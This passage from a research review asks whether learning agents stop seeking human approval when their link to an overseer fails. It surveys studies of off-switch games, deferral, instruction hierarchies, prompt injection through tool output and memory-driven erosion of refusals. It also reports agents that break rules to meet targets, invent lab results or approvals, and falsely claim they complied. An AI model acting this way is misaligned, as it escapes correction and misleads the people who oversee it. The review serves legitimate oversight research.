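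The theory also assumes that the person answers every request for approval with a yes or a no. Silence is possible only at the supervised level, where it means that the person watching saw no reason to step in. If the link were jammed, an override could not arrive, but the agent would still count the silence in its own favour and might come to prefer more autonomy because nobody had been able to stop it. This would be a misuse of the model, which requires a supervisor who is present and able to intervene, but it is an easy mistake to make on a battlefield.

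*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an idealised agent that can hand any decision to a mentor. The agent assigns a probability to each of a large collection of possible models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to, say, 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. It tends to defer when it estimates that the mentor could do much better than this worst case, and it always defers when every policy open to it has a worst-case value of zero.

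Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, while the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that, for a very broad range of events, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause an event that has not happened before. The designers don't have to know which events to worry about. The calculations are intractable except for very simple collections of models, so the agent is mainly useful as a standard to approximate.

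In this theory, the mentor chooses an action every time the agent defers. If the mentor were silent, the agent would have no rule for what to do when it most needs one, since it is certain to defer when all its own options look potentially worthless.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops the Bayesian calculations. Its agent risks an irreparable mistake at each step and tries to maximise the probability of never making one. The first result is that, in general, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor would have avoided one. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, where the right action in one reveals nothing about the right action in the others. An agent that rarely asks gets no advice about most sections, so it has to guess.

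Stronger guarantees are possible if the mentor's policy comes from a class that ordinary learning methods can handle, and if what is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for which the agent's total shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking both approach zero as the number of steps grows. The agent looks for an earlier situation in which the mentor chose the action it is considering. If none is similar enough to the present one, it asks the mentor.

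The agent also asks at random, with a probability that the designers set in advance. If a single number describes each situation and the agent will run for a million steps, the formula gives an average of one random query every ten steps. The agent uses these queries to choose among candidate policies, but like probes, they continue even after a run of disappointing results.

A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extended the guarantee to agents whose actions have lasting effects and who must earn reward as well as avoid disaster. The number of requests for help over T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Leaving out constants, that is about 32,000 requests in a million steps if n is 1, but about 530,000 if n is 10. Plaut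 and colleagues concede that the bound is "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They also acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available, and leave learning without one to future work.

Both proofs assume that the mentor answers every query, but the 2024 algorithm still suggests how an agent should treat silence. The algorithm adds a situation to its memory only together with the mentor's choice of action. If the mentor did not answer, the algorithm would add nothing, the situation would remain unfamiliar, and the agent would ask again the next time something similar occurred. The agent would still need a fallback rule for what to do until the mentor answered.

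### Telling competence from resignation

The number of requests doesn't show whether an agent needs less help or gets no answers, so a test has to vary something else.

One way to test what an agent learns from silence is to train two copies on the same incidents, one with a commander who answers and one whose link to the commander is jammed. The testers then give both copies a working link and present them with some incidents like those in training and some that are new in a way that matters.

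| Incident on the working link | Agent that needs less help | Agent that got no answers |
|---|---|---|
| Like those in training | Doesn't ask, and acts as the commander would have ordered | Doesn't ask, and may act differently |
| Unfamiliar | Asks | Doesn't ask |

Both rows are necessary. An agent that gave up on asking about familiar incidents may still ask about unfamiliar ones because it has not yet had a bad experience asking about them. To catch this, the testers have to compare what the agent did without asking with what the commander would have said. In the field, where there is usually no second copy, operators could check whether the decline in requests followed a run of answers or a run of silences, and occasionally insert an unfamiliar drill.

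The test works for requests for help, but requests for permission are different because the commander may want the chance to refuse even when the agent can predict the answer. If a standing order requires approval before deletion, the agent should keep asking even as it becomes more competent. Gated exploration handles this well because the agent needs a person's permission to stop asking for approval.

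### Uncertainty as a reason to ask

So far, designers have had to give the agent a reason to ask by adding a schedule, a bonus or a rule. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) look for a reason in the agent's own goal. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off. The person knows the value of acting, U, but the robot doesn't. Switching off has a value of zero.

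Suppose Blue-17 plans to wipe a peer's software and estimates a 70% chance that this is worth 10 to the commander and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the agent waits and the commander judges correctly, the wipe goes ahead only if it is beneficial, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, which is 6 more than acting at once.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The robot learns from a refusal that the action would have done harm, and so that asking was worthwhile, whereas the Q-learning agent counted a refusal as a loss because its reward left out the harm.

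One limit on this reason to wait is the quality of the person's judgement. If the commander makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the stakes, waiting is worth 7 − 13e, and the agent does better to act at once when e is above about 0.46. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Their example is a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

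The argument also requires that the person's response depend on U. If the response is random and unrelated to U, as silence from a jammed radio is, waiting never beats the better of the other two options.

Suppose the link works only some of the time. The agent gets a correct decision with probability p and acts alone if no reply comes, and asking reduces its payoff by 1, as before. Asking is then worth 7p + (1 − p) − 1, or 6p, and acting at once is worth 1, so the agent asks only if p is above one sixth. If it must do nothing when no reply comes, asking is worth 7p − 1, so p must be above two sevenths. Uncertainty about the commander's wishes makes a reply more valuable, but the agent still weighs that value against the chance of getting one and can still learn to stop asking. It would then need probes or other evidence to discover that the link had returned.

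Designers can't solve this by making the agent as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an agent more uncertain than the evidence justifies is more willing to wait but less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, because too much certainty gives a robot less reason to defer to an irrational person, and too much uncertainty makes it defer so much that it gets little done.

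The game also consists of a single decision, in which the person is the robot's only source of information about U. A learning agent has other sources, and its uncertainty shrinks as it learns. Suppose Blue-17 comes to believe that wiping a peer is good with probability 0.99. Acting at once is then worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9, and the difference of 0.2 is too little to justify asking. If the belief came from the commander's past decisions, designers might want Blue-17 to ask less often. But Blue-17 could become just as confident during a long spell of jamming, from a reward that recorded each piece of malware it defeated and none of the harm that a commander would have prevented.

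## Experiments on whether trained agents abandon a channel

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the warning about Blue-17. Such a test would train an agent while its channel to an overseer was unreliable, repair the channel, and measure whether the agent began asking the overseer again. Existing experiments cover parts of the argument, though most were designed to study other questions.

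### An overseer who ignores half the requests

The closest experiment is in *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025). At each step, the agent chooses whether to act alone or ask, and an overseer simultaneously chooses whether to listen. The overseer can change the agent's action only if the agent asks and the overseer is listening. If the agent asks and the overseer isn't listening, the planned action goes ahead, much as Blue-17 acts alone after hearing nothing.

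In the first version, a simulated agent learned an efficient route across a 10-by-12 grid, and the researchers then placed lava at three points along it. The agent and the overseer learned from a shared reward, which subtracted 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and for overseeing. Early in training, each intervened about half the time, so roughly half the agent's requests presumably had no effect, but the agent kept asking. The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the agent and the overseer both ended up intervening 28.2% of the time.

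The rewards probably explain this. At the edge of the lava, asking lowers the agent's reward by 0.1, and a request that the overseer notices prevents a loss of 50, so asking is worthwhile if the overseer has more than a 0.2% chance of noticing. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the threshold was 25%. The overseer also became more attentive where it mattered, because it was learning too.

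In the second version, Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and one as the overseer. The tasks were simulated errands, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, with instructions that left out something important. The two copies trained on 114 scenarios and were tested on 30 new ones. Across ten runs, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky decision points and at 3.9% of safe ones, although in one run it asked at 19.3% of the safe ones.

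This is good evidence that an agent can learn from experience when to ask, if its reward accounts for the harm that asking prevents. It is much weaker evidence about Blue-17, because the channel never broke and the overseer was a model trained to cooperate. The reward also counted every violation, whereas De Lucia and colleagues suggest rewarding Blue-17 for defeating malware. Overman and Bayati leave tests with human overseers to future work.

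An agent can also behave differently depending on whether help is available. *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021) includes an image-labelling task called "ask for help only when it is available", in which agents almost never asked when help was unavailable. An agent can do this without giving up on help altogether only if it has some sign of whether help is available, and a jammed radio gives Blue-17 no such sign.

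*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives some support to the claim that an agent would fail to resume asking. In its text puzzles, a rule change can disable the tool that normally removes an obstacle, and the model then has to switch to another. Whether reinforcement learning taught the model to switch depended on how often it already used the new tool and won, and the researchers could predict the outcome by estimating this rate before training. Similarly, an agent that sends no requests over a restored link gives training no successful request to reinforce. However, the puzzles require a new action, while Blue-17 would have to return to an old one.

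### Questions that draw out less

An agent can also come to make less use of a channel that works. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models on tasks that require asking questions. In one task, the model reads a short medical case, questions a simulated patient and chooses an answer. The reward depends only on the final answer. As training went on, the reward rose, but each question did not draw out more new facts, and in some runs it drew out fewer.

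The researchers then replaced every reply from the patient with "Unknown". This lowered the model's score from 41.25 to 30.5 before training and from 61 to 55.5 after training, so the replies added about half as much to the score after training as before.

They argue that asking good questions and using the answers depend on each other. A good question earns no credit if the model ignores the reply, and a model that asks poor questions gets few replies it can learn from. To check this, they kept the questions the same and had a stronger model or a fixed rule process the replies. Informative questions were then much more strongly linked to reward. This resembles the economic model in which sending and reading a message both take effort, except that here both failures occur in one agent.

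Some of the change may be an ordinary gain in competence. The trained model scored higher without any replies than the untrained model did with them, so it had clearly become better at working from the initial case description. But a measure of consistency also rose from 78.7 to 92.8, meaning the model stuck to its first judgement more often, and that looks less like competence.

Zou and colleagues reduced the problem by shifting credit within each attempt towards questions that had brought out new information. This improved final scores by up to 60 points across nine tasks. The method would need changes before it could protect requests for permission. When a commander gives an expected "yes", the agent learns no new fact, so the method would count the request as a wasted turn.

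Another approach is to reward the agent directly for asking. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gave a model feedback on each call to a person, and the model learned to ask more necessary questions and fewer unnecessary ones. Training only on database tasks also improved its questions in software engineering, and vice versa. This supports giving a bonus for proper requests, at least when the agent needs information.

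In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used records of past missions to teach a robot when to call its human supervisor. The robot learned from how helpful earlier interventions had been and how much progress it had made alone. It sent fewer unnecessary alerts, explored more efficiently and gave novices better support without making experts perform worse. This is a sensible design for a supervisor who normally responds. But if the records came from a period when the supervisor was overloaded, the same method might teach the robot that calling doesn't help.

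### Agents that never start using a channel

Earlier research on learning agents often ran into a more basic problem, that the agents didn't use their message channel at all. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) explains that this happens because agents without an agreed language start by sending random messages, which puts them in the babbling equilibrium from the signalling models.

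Two agents that aren't using a channel can have trouble starting, even though slight use by either gives the other something to learn from. If the listener has one clearly best action without any message, a slightly informative message won't change what it should do, so the sender earns nothing for sending one. Training methods often reward randomness to encourage exploration, which makes matters worse by keeping the messages close to random.

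Eccles and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, added two terms to the training objective. The first encourages the sender to send different messages in different situations. It builds on a quantity called mutual information:

I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x)

Here m is the message, x is what the sender has experienced, and H measures unpredictability. The quantity is high when the messages vary a lot overall but are predictable to anyone who knows what the sender has experienced. Directly maximising it led to poor solutions, so the researchers aimed for moderate predictability instead. The second term encourages the listener to act differently on the messages it receives than it would on blank ones.

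The two terms only get the agents to use the channel. Most ways of satisfying them earn little reward, but once the channel is in use, ordinary learning can make the messages more useful. In one test, the sender saw a handwritten digit and chose one of 20 messages, while the listener saw a second digit and had to name the sum. A listener that ignored the messages could be right only about one time in ten. The added terms made it easier for the agents to learn to communicate, and made communication appear more consistently in a treasure hunt on a grid.

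Blue-17 already has a message format, and abandoning a channel is different from failing to start using one. The work matters more for a command node that also learns, because the listening term might keep the node from learning to ignore its agents.

Contractor, Li and Al Mallah (2025) later tested learned messages in *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*. They put a defending agent in each section of a simulated network, with a scripted attacker heading for an important server. The agents could send each other one-bit messages and had to learn what to use them for. The researchers compared them with agents trained by QMix, a method that uses information about the whole network during training.

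In the simplest games, the agents sometimes used the bit to warn that the attacker was scanning, but they never settled on a consistent way to communicate. With the defenders' monitoring set to detect half of the attacker's activity, they scored −8.2 on average, against −7.3 for QMix. Scores are penalties, so numbers closer to zero are better. The researchers then gave messages a definite use. Normally an agent could analyse a device only after detecting a threat itself, but now it could also do so after receiving a message from another agent. The messaging agents' score improved to −6.4, against −7.1 for QMix, although scores varied between runs by more than that difference. In a larger network where agents could also block traffic, the gap was much wider, with −26.4 for the messaging agents and −43.4 for QMix.

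These results suggest that agents use a channel more when a message enables an action that serves their goals. The results don't show how much of the gain came from the messages, because the experiments compared two training methods, not the same agents with and without a channel. The messaging agents also learned by passing training signals through the channel, a technique that Eccles and colleagues criticise for treating several agents as one. Separate agents in the field could not pass those signals over a jammed link.

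Other researchers make the channel unreliable on purpose. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) describes a method by Kim and colleagues that randomly drops messages in training so that agents can cope with losses later. It also describes a method by Yuan and colleagues in which agents learn how long to wait for a message. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) trains an adversary to find and block the most important channels. The agents respond by spreading their communication over other channels, as Blue-17 does when it turns to its peers. In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), Pina, De Silva and Artaud report that their agents kept performing well when they had to compress their messages heavily.

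These come closest to training under jamming. They train teams to perform well while messages are missing, which doesn't require the agents to resume sending when the link recovers. An agent may even cope by learning to rely less on messages.

### Penalties on calling for help

Language models that learn to use tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, usually earn their reward for a correct answer however many calls they make, so they may call a tool even for elementary arithmetic. Subtracting some reward for every call can discourage this, but Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning When Not to Act* that a uniform penalty can suppress useful calls too. If the penalty is strong early in training, the model may learn to avoid tools before it discovers where they help.

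This is quite close to the 2019 warning, except that it concerns a tool instead of a commander. The paper doesn't test the claim directly, because its comparisons leave out OTC, the penalty method it criticises. It does report that its own method, Efficient Agentic Policy Optimization (EAPO), became less accurate when the penalty was too strong.

EAPO has the model attempt each question 16 times, with tools switched off in at least two of the attempts. If some attempts succeed without tools, the tools probably weren't necessary. The method also counts how many attempts fail, as a measure of the question's difficulty. It then changes the reward R for each attempt to

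[d + (1 − d) e^(−β(c − c_min))] × R

where d is the share of the 16 attempts that failed, c is the number of tool calls in this attempt, c_min is the smallest number of calls in any correct attempt, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose β is 1, and one attempt succeeded with no tool calls and another with two. If 14 of the 16 attempts were correct, the question was easy, and the two-call attempt keeps about 24% of its reward. If only those two were correct, the question was hard, and the two-call attempt keeps about 89%. If no attempt had succeeded with fewer than two calls, the two-call attempt would keep its full reward.

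Chen and colleagues tested three models on nine sets of mathematical and factual questions. Compared with GRPO, a standard training method, EAPO improved average performance by 7% to 10% in relative terms and reduced tool calls by 18% to 25%. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the reduction came entirely from the factual questions, where average calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08. In mathematics they rose slightly, from 0.96 to 0.99. When the researchers removed the adjusted reward, calls on one factual set rose from 1.99 to 3.49 and the answers got somewhat worse.

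EAPO compares many attempts at the same problem, which Blue-17 could make in a simulator but not in a battle. A more serious difficulty is that if Blue-17 can defeat the malware without its commander's permission, EAPO would class the request for permission as unnecessary and penalise it most heavily in the easiest incidents. A method meant to reduce the overuse of tools could therefore teach an agent to stop asking for permission, unless the designers exempted those requests.

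*Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) directly tested penalties for calling a person. In one simulated world, an agent penalized for each call to an expert could not learn to finish its task with two calls, at any penalty size the researchers tried. They suggest that a high penalty distorted the original reward and interfered with learning the task. Their alternative used the agent's uncertainty to decide when to call, and it handled different limits on the number of calls better. The penalized agent failed to learn to use an expert sparingly, in a setting where the expert had not stopped answering.

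An instruction can have a similar effect without training. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) told models that tool calls were expensive and to make few of them. For each call saved per task, one small model lost 17.3 points of accuracy on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones.

*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) gives a model separate credit for deciding to call a tool and for using the result. If a search doesn't help, the model gets negative credit for using the result, so it learns to discard bad output. When the researchers forced the model to call a tool that returned nothing useful, on 200 questions it could answer by itself, its accuracy fell only slightly. Because the calls were forced, the test doesn't show whether the model would have kept making them by choice. But separate credit could help Blue-17 learn to reject a forged reply without learning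 to stop asking.

### After a call fails

Several tests examine what language models do when a tool fails. The models were no longer learning, so the results show how an agent reacts within a task, not what it would learn from many failures.

*ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simulated applications for messaging, shopping, share trading and other jobs, with more than 300 tools, some of which failed at random. The best model completed 55.31% of 47 tasks, while human volunteers completed 93.61%. One of the main problems was "strategic defeatism", in which a model explains why it failed instead of trying to recover. GPT-5.1 often "politely gives up" after an access-token error. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well be more persistent.

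Other models instead repeat calls that have failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that the record of a call that had just failed made every small language model tested more likely to repeat it. Telling the model not to repeat itself didn't help, but changing the context without showing it the failed call again did. In *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), both strong and weak models often retried immediately after their first failed call. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) suggests that training with GRPO reinforced repeated tool calls in some of its runs because GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit.

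So some models don't usually give up after an error, and Blue-17 might instead flood a jammed link with requests. That would be a different fault, and in a battle the requests could reveal the agent's position.

Agents seem much more likely to recover from a failure when they know what caused it. *Beyond Function Calling* reports that most of the failed tasks succeeded when the models received a brief explanation of what was wrong with the tool environment. It concludes that the models could usually have recovered but hadn't identified the problem. This supports telling an agent whether its link is jammed, its commander is busy or its request has been refused, when someone can find out.

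An agent that notices a problem doesn't always change what it does next. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a model that noticed a word-counting tool was missing, told the user, and then carried out the later steps anyway. This is one of 25 examples in the paper, which doesn't say how common the behavior is. A commander would at least receive a report, but possibly after the agent had done something irreversible.

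### Learning from a memory of past successes

An agent's behaviour can also change while its underlying model stays the same. Many language-model agents store notes on past tasks and read them before starting new ones. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that went through three rounds of software problems and wrote down the strategies that had worked. When asked to write harmful code, the agent refused 99.4% of requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

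The agent formed this memory from ordinary coding work, and nobody was trying to make it less careful. This is probably the best evidence that experience can weaken a limit by accident. However, the agent became less willing to refuse a harmful request, not less willing to ask an overseer.

In a second experiment, the researchers wrote the agents' memories. They prepared 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose what had earned good feedback over the interests of the user or the business. One medical agent, whose history showed good feedback for reassurance, advised a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. GPT-5 was the least likely to choose past feedback over these interests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most likely.

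These histories show what a model will do with a misleading record, but not how often an agent would produce one. Shao and colleagues also let an agent build its own history over 100 rounds of simulated customer service, and reported similar behaviour. They tested it on only ten queries at a time, so most of the evidence comes from the hand-built cases.

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) followed the same kind of change over three rounds. It gave each agent a memory that mixed correct and misleading entries, and added the agent's own responses to that memory after each round. In some runs, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and complained about safe but inconvenient answers. The experiment used 108 questions on subjects such as health and finance, and 83 tasks that required using tools over several steps.

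With this biased feedback and no defence, Qwen3-235B, one of the larger models, gave unsafe responses to 76.9% of the questions in the first round and 83.1% in the third. In the tool tasks the figure rose from 74.7% to 90.4%. Most of the unsafe behaviour was therefore present from the start and came from the memory the researchers supplied. Only the later increase shows the agent getting worse as it gathered experience.

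The researchers tried adding safety instructions, then also gave the agent a tool for correcting its memory. The table shows how often Qwen3-235B responded unsafely in the third round, with biased feedback.

| Defence | Questions | Tool tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 90.4% |
| Safety instructions | 53.7% | 85.5% |
| Safety instructions and memory correction | 26.9% | 81.7% |

Both defences helped considerably with questions but very little with tool tasks, which are closer to what Blue-17 does. One possible reason is that a false statement about health is easier to recognise than a missing check in a procedure that appears to have worked. A note that Blue-17 acted alone and defeated the malware would be similarly hard to recognise as a problem, because everything in it could be true.

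Neither Xie and colleagues nor Shao and colleagues included a memory of unanswered requests. Testing one would take fairly little compute, because it needs no training. Researchers could give an agent a log in which its commander never replied and its solo actions succeeded, tell it that the link was working again, and count how often it asked before a destructive step. A second log in which the commander had replied and refused would show whether the agent treated silence and refusal differently.

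## Experiments on whether language-model agents obey rules and refer decisions upward

How much good behaviour an agent can lose through experience depends on how much it starts with. Researchers have measured this starting behaviour in language models by giving them conflicting instructions, targets they can't honestly meet, and decisions above their authority. The models did not learn during these tests, so the results describe how agents behave before they have learned from experience, such as having their requests go unanswered.

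### Ranking instructions by authority

A language model receives all its instructions as text, whether they come from the developer's system message, the user, or documents and web pages that a tool has fetched. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. Operating systems avoid this by giving programs different privileges. The paper proposed training models to treat instructions similarly and defer to the more privileged one when two conflict.

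Current models are fairly good at obeying the higher authority when there are only two levels. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, five times each. In some, the user asked for something the system message had forbidden, such as saying a banned word. In others, the conflicting instruction was hidden in text that a tool returned. On average, the models obeyed the higher authority in 84.6% of the conflicts with a user and 69.6% of those with a tool.

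The second figure matters more for Blue-17, which received a forged reply from a fellow agent. Blue-17 could check a digital signature, while a language model without such a check has to judge a message by its content and source. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% against users but 61.2% against tools, so success with users doesn't guarantee success with tools. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction hidden in a tool's output.

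Results also varied widely by kind of instruction. Models resisted 94.0% of hidden instructions to close other people's support tickets, but only 45.9% of those to change the language of the answer. In conflicts with users, they kept a ban on one named tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. A commander's order to do nothing until further notice might therefore be less effective than an order not to take a particular step. McCauley and colleagues work for a security company, which has an interest in finding weaknesses, but the models they tested did well on control tasks without a conflict, so general incompetence doesn't explain the failures.

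A real chain of command has more than two levels. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tagged instructions with up to 12 levels of authority in 853 tasks. In the coding tasks, for example, one instruction might require two-space indentation and another four, and the model had to follow the one with higher authority. Leading models passed about 40% of the tasks. According to *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 passed 39.5%, although it scores above 99% on conventional tests with two levels.

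Strict scoring accounts for part of the drop. A coding task has six winning instructions on average, and one mistake fails the task. If a model had an independent 86% chance of following each of six instructions, it would pass about 40% of such tasks. But scores also fell as Zhang and colleagues added levels, so the ranking causes some of the difficulty. Changing only the format of the tags lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 by more than 8%, which is worrying because the format doesn't affect which instruction outranks another. Ordinary software can compare two ranks without error, so designers might do better to let a program settle the conflicts it can detect before the model sees them.

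*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared how eight models handled conflicting instructions. Some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and some showed no effect of where an instruction came from. The conflicts concerned formatting, wording and style, so the results may not predict what a model does when the stakes are higher.

Agents also have to decide whether to believe a claim of authority. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), researchers asked agents to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice denying them access. All the agents stopped. When the prompt claimed that they had authorisation, the most capable model went ahead, but agents running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, gave more weight to the notice and still stopped. The claim could have been true, so going ahead wasn't obviously wrong, but an agent that can't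 verify such a claim can be misled by whoever writes its prompt.

### Breaking a rule to reach a target

An agent may also break a rule without being told to. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which an agent has a performance target and can reach it most easily by violating a legal, ethical or safety rule.

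In one scenario, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial. It is instructed to respect privacy laws and invite only patients who meet the medical criteria, and the trial needs 50 invitations a day. The database contains 30 eligible patients and 25 whose laboratory results are slightly too high. An honest agent would invite 30 and miss the target. MiniMax-M2.7 decided without evidence that the 25 high results might be data entry errors, and replaced them with invented ones.

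Each scenario has two versions. In the "mandated" version, the user tells the agent to make sure it reaches the target. In the "incentivized" version, the user only explains what depends on reaching it. Four language models scored each run from 0 to 5, and Li and colleagues counted a median score of 3 or more as a deliberate violation. The table gives the share of runs with a violation for five of the 12 models.

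| Model | Told to reach the target | Told only what depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 45.0% | 27.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.2% | 56.4% |

Across all 12 models, 473 pairs of runs were complete. The agent broke the rule in both runs in 109 pairs, only in the run with an order to reach the target in 50, and only in the run without that order in 30. The violation rate was about 34% with the order and 29% without it, so most of the rule-breaking under the order would probably have happened without it.

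Neither version orders the agent to break a rule, since a manager who insists on 50 patients hasn't asked anyone to falsify a laboratory result. In many of the tests by McCauley and colleagues, the user directly asks the model to violate the system message, which is closer to a forbidden order. In a matched set of these requests, models kept the rule 78.3% of the time when the system message stated it plainly, and 93.2% when the message also told them to ignore attempts to override it. Most of those rules were less serious than a ban on falsifying medical records, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. But the increase suggests that designers can prepare a model for a forbidden order by warning it in advance. A target is harder to guard against this way, because the agent itself comes up with the violation.

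Li and colleagues later asked each model to judge its own runs. Of the 11 models that had broken a rule, seven identified at least 82% of their violations as unethical, so ignorance doesn't explain most of the violations. This behaviour resembles that of the "AI henchman" in the legal proposal. Li and colleagues recommend training agents to treat legal and ethical requirements as constraints instead of penalties.

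Newer models were not reliably safer. The violation rate rose from 6.3% with GPT-5.1 to 21.2% with GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% with Grok 4.1 to 62.8% with Grok 4.20. It fell in five of the nine model families compared, though some of those changes could be chance. An organisation that updates an agent's model would need to test the agent again, even if its rules stayed the same.

This still doesn't test obedience to the law as O'Keefe and colleagues imagine it. Some scenarios name a statute, such as the U.S. health privacy law HIPAA, but the judges apply a general scale of misconduct and don't examine what the statute requires. MAC-Bench, another 2026 benchmark, pressures the agent to break rules taken from legal and regulatory texts, but it gives the agent those rules in the system message. An agent at work would often have to discover that a law applied and then interpret it. Testing that would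 require lawyers to settle the right answer to each case, including cases where lawyers disagree.

### When the approver is away

The agents in *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) are in the situation closest to Blue-17's. An employee of a simulated organisation gives the agent an everyday job and leaves. Finishing the job would break a rule, such as one requiring two signatures on a payment that has only one. Everyone who could approve an exception is away, and the agent cannot send them a request. It can either do the permitted part of the job, then stop and report, or break the rule and finish.

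Lee and colleagues tested 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download, on 97 such scenarios. In one version, the user stated the rule, and in another, it appeared in an internal document that the agent was instructed to consult for the task. They also varied how hard the surrounding software pushed the agent to finish. Under "persistence", the agent had instructions not to stop until the job was done, and an automated message sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

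| Where the rule appeared | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98.3% of the document violations with persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used one of the organisation's work tools. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning. Many agents then used an emergency option meant for other situations. One, based on Gemma 4 12B, wrote that the option was only for re-sending payments the bank had returned, but used it to release a research grant anyway. When the user had stated the rule, the same model kept to it through six messages telling it to continue.

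A document of this kind would usually include a standing order to ask before deleting anything. These results suggest that designers should repeat that order in the instructions for each task, which would take almost no effort. They also suggest caution about telling an agent never to give up. A cyber-defence agent needs persistence to be useful, but being told never to give up may lead it to treat a missing approval as an obstacle to get around.

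Neither result is inevitable, because violation rates varied by model. With persistence and the rule in a document, they ranged from 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b to 1.0% for GLM 5.3. Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models and used only one software framework. Because the agents could not send requests, the benchmark doesn't show how many would have asked if they could.

The agents' final reports are perhaps more troubling for a commander. A judge model compared these reports with what the agents had done in 178 violations that occurred only with persistence. In 60 of them, the agent reported that it had complied. Muse Glimmer 30B recorded an approval that a chief financial officer had never given, submitted a regulatory return on that basis, and presented the approval as fact.

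Lee and colleagues found that some agents will claim to have obeyed a rule they have broken, so a commander who relied on the agents' reports would not find out about the violation. The study did not directly test for Hernandez Delgado's "performative compliance", because it did not vary whether the agents thought anyone was watching.

### Acting too soon and asking too often

An agent that referred every decision upward would never act without approval, but it would have no latitude and would overwhelm its commander. A useful test therefore has to count both unnecessary referrals and actions taken without required approval.

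*DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tests eight models on 600 situations taken from public records, such as reports on aviation accidents and emergencies. In each situation, a supervisor or colleague makes a request, and the model must comply, refuse or escalate. Each of these responses is correct in about a third of the situations. Every request appears in four versions: neutral, urgent, appealing to authority, and suggesting that others agree. This makes 2,400 cases in total.

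Working alone, the models chose correctly 59.1% of the time on average. They escalated only 3.8% of the requests they should have settled themselves, but some models rarely escalated because they complied too readily. Qwen-2.5-7B never escalated needlessly, yet complying was the right answer in only 40.6% of the cases where it complied. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 90.3% of the cases where it complied, and its rate of needless escalation was only 5.3%.

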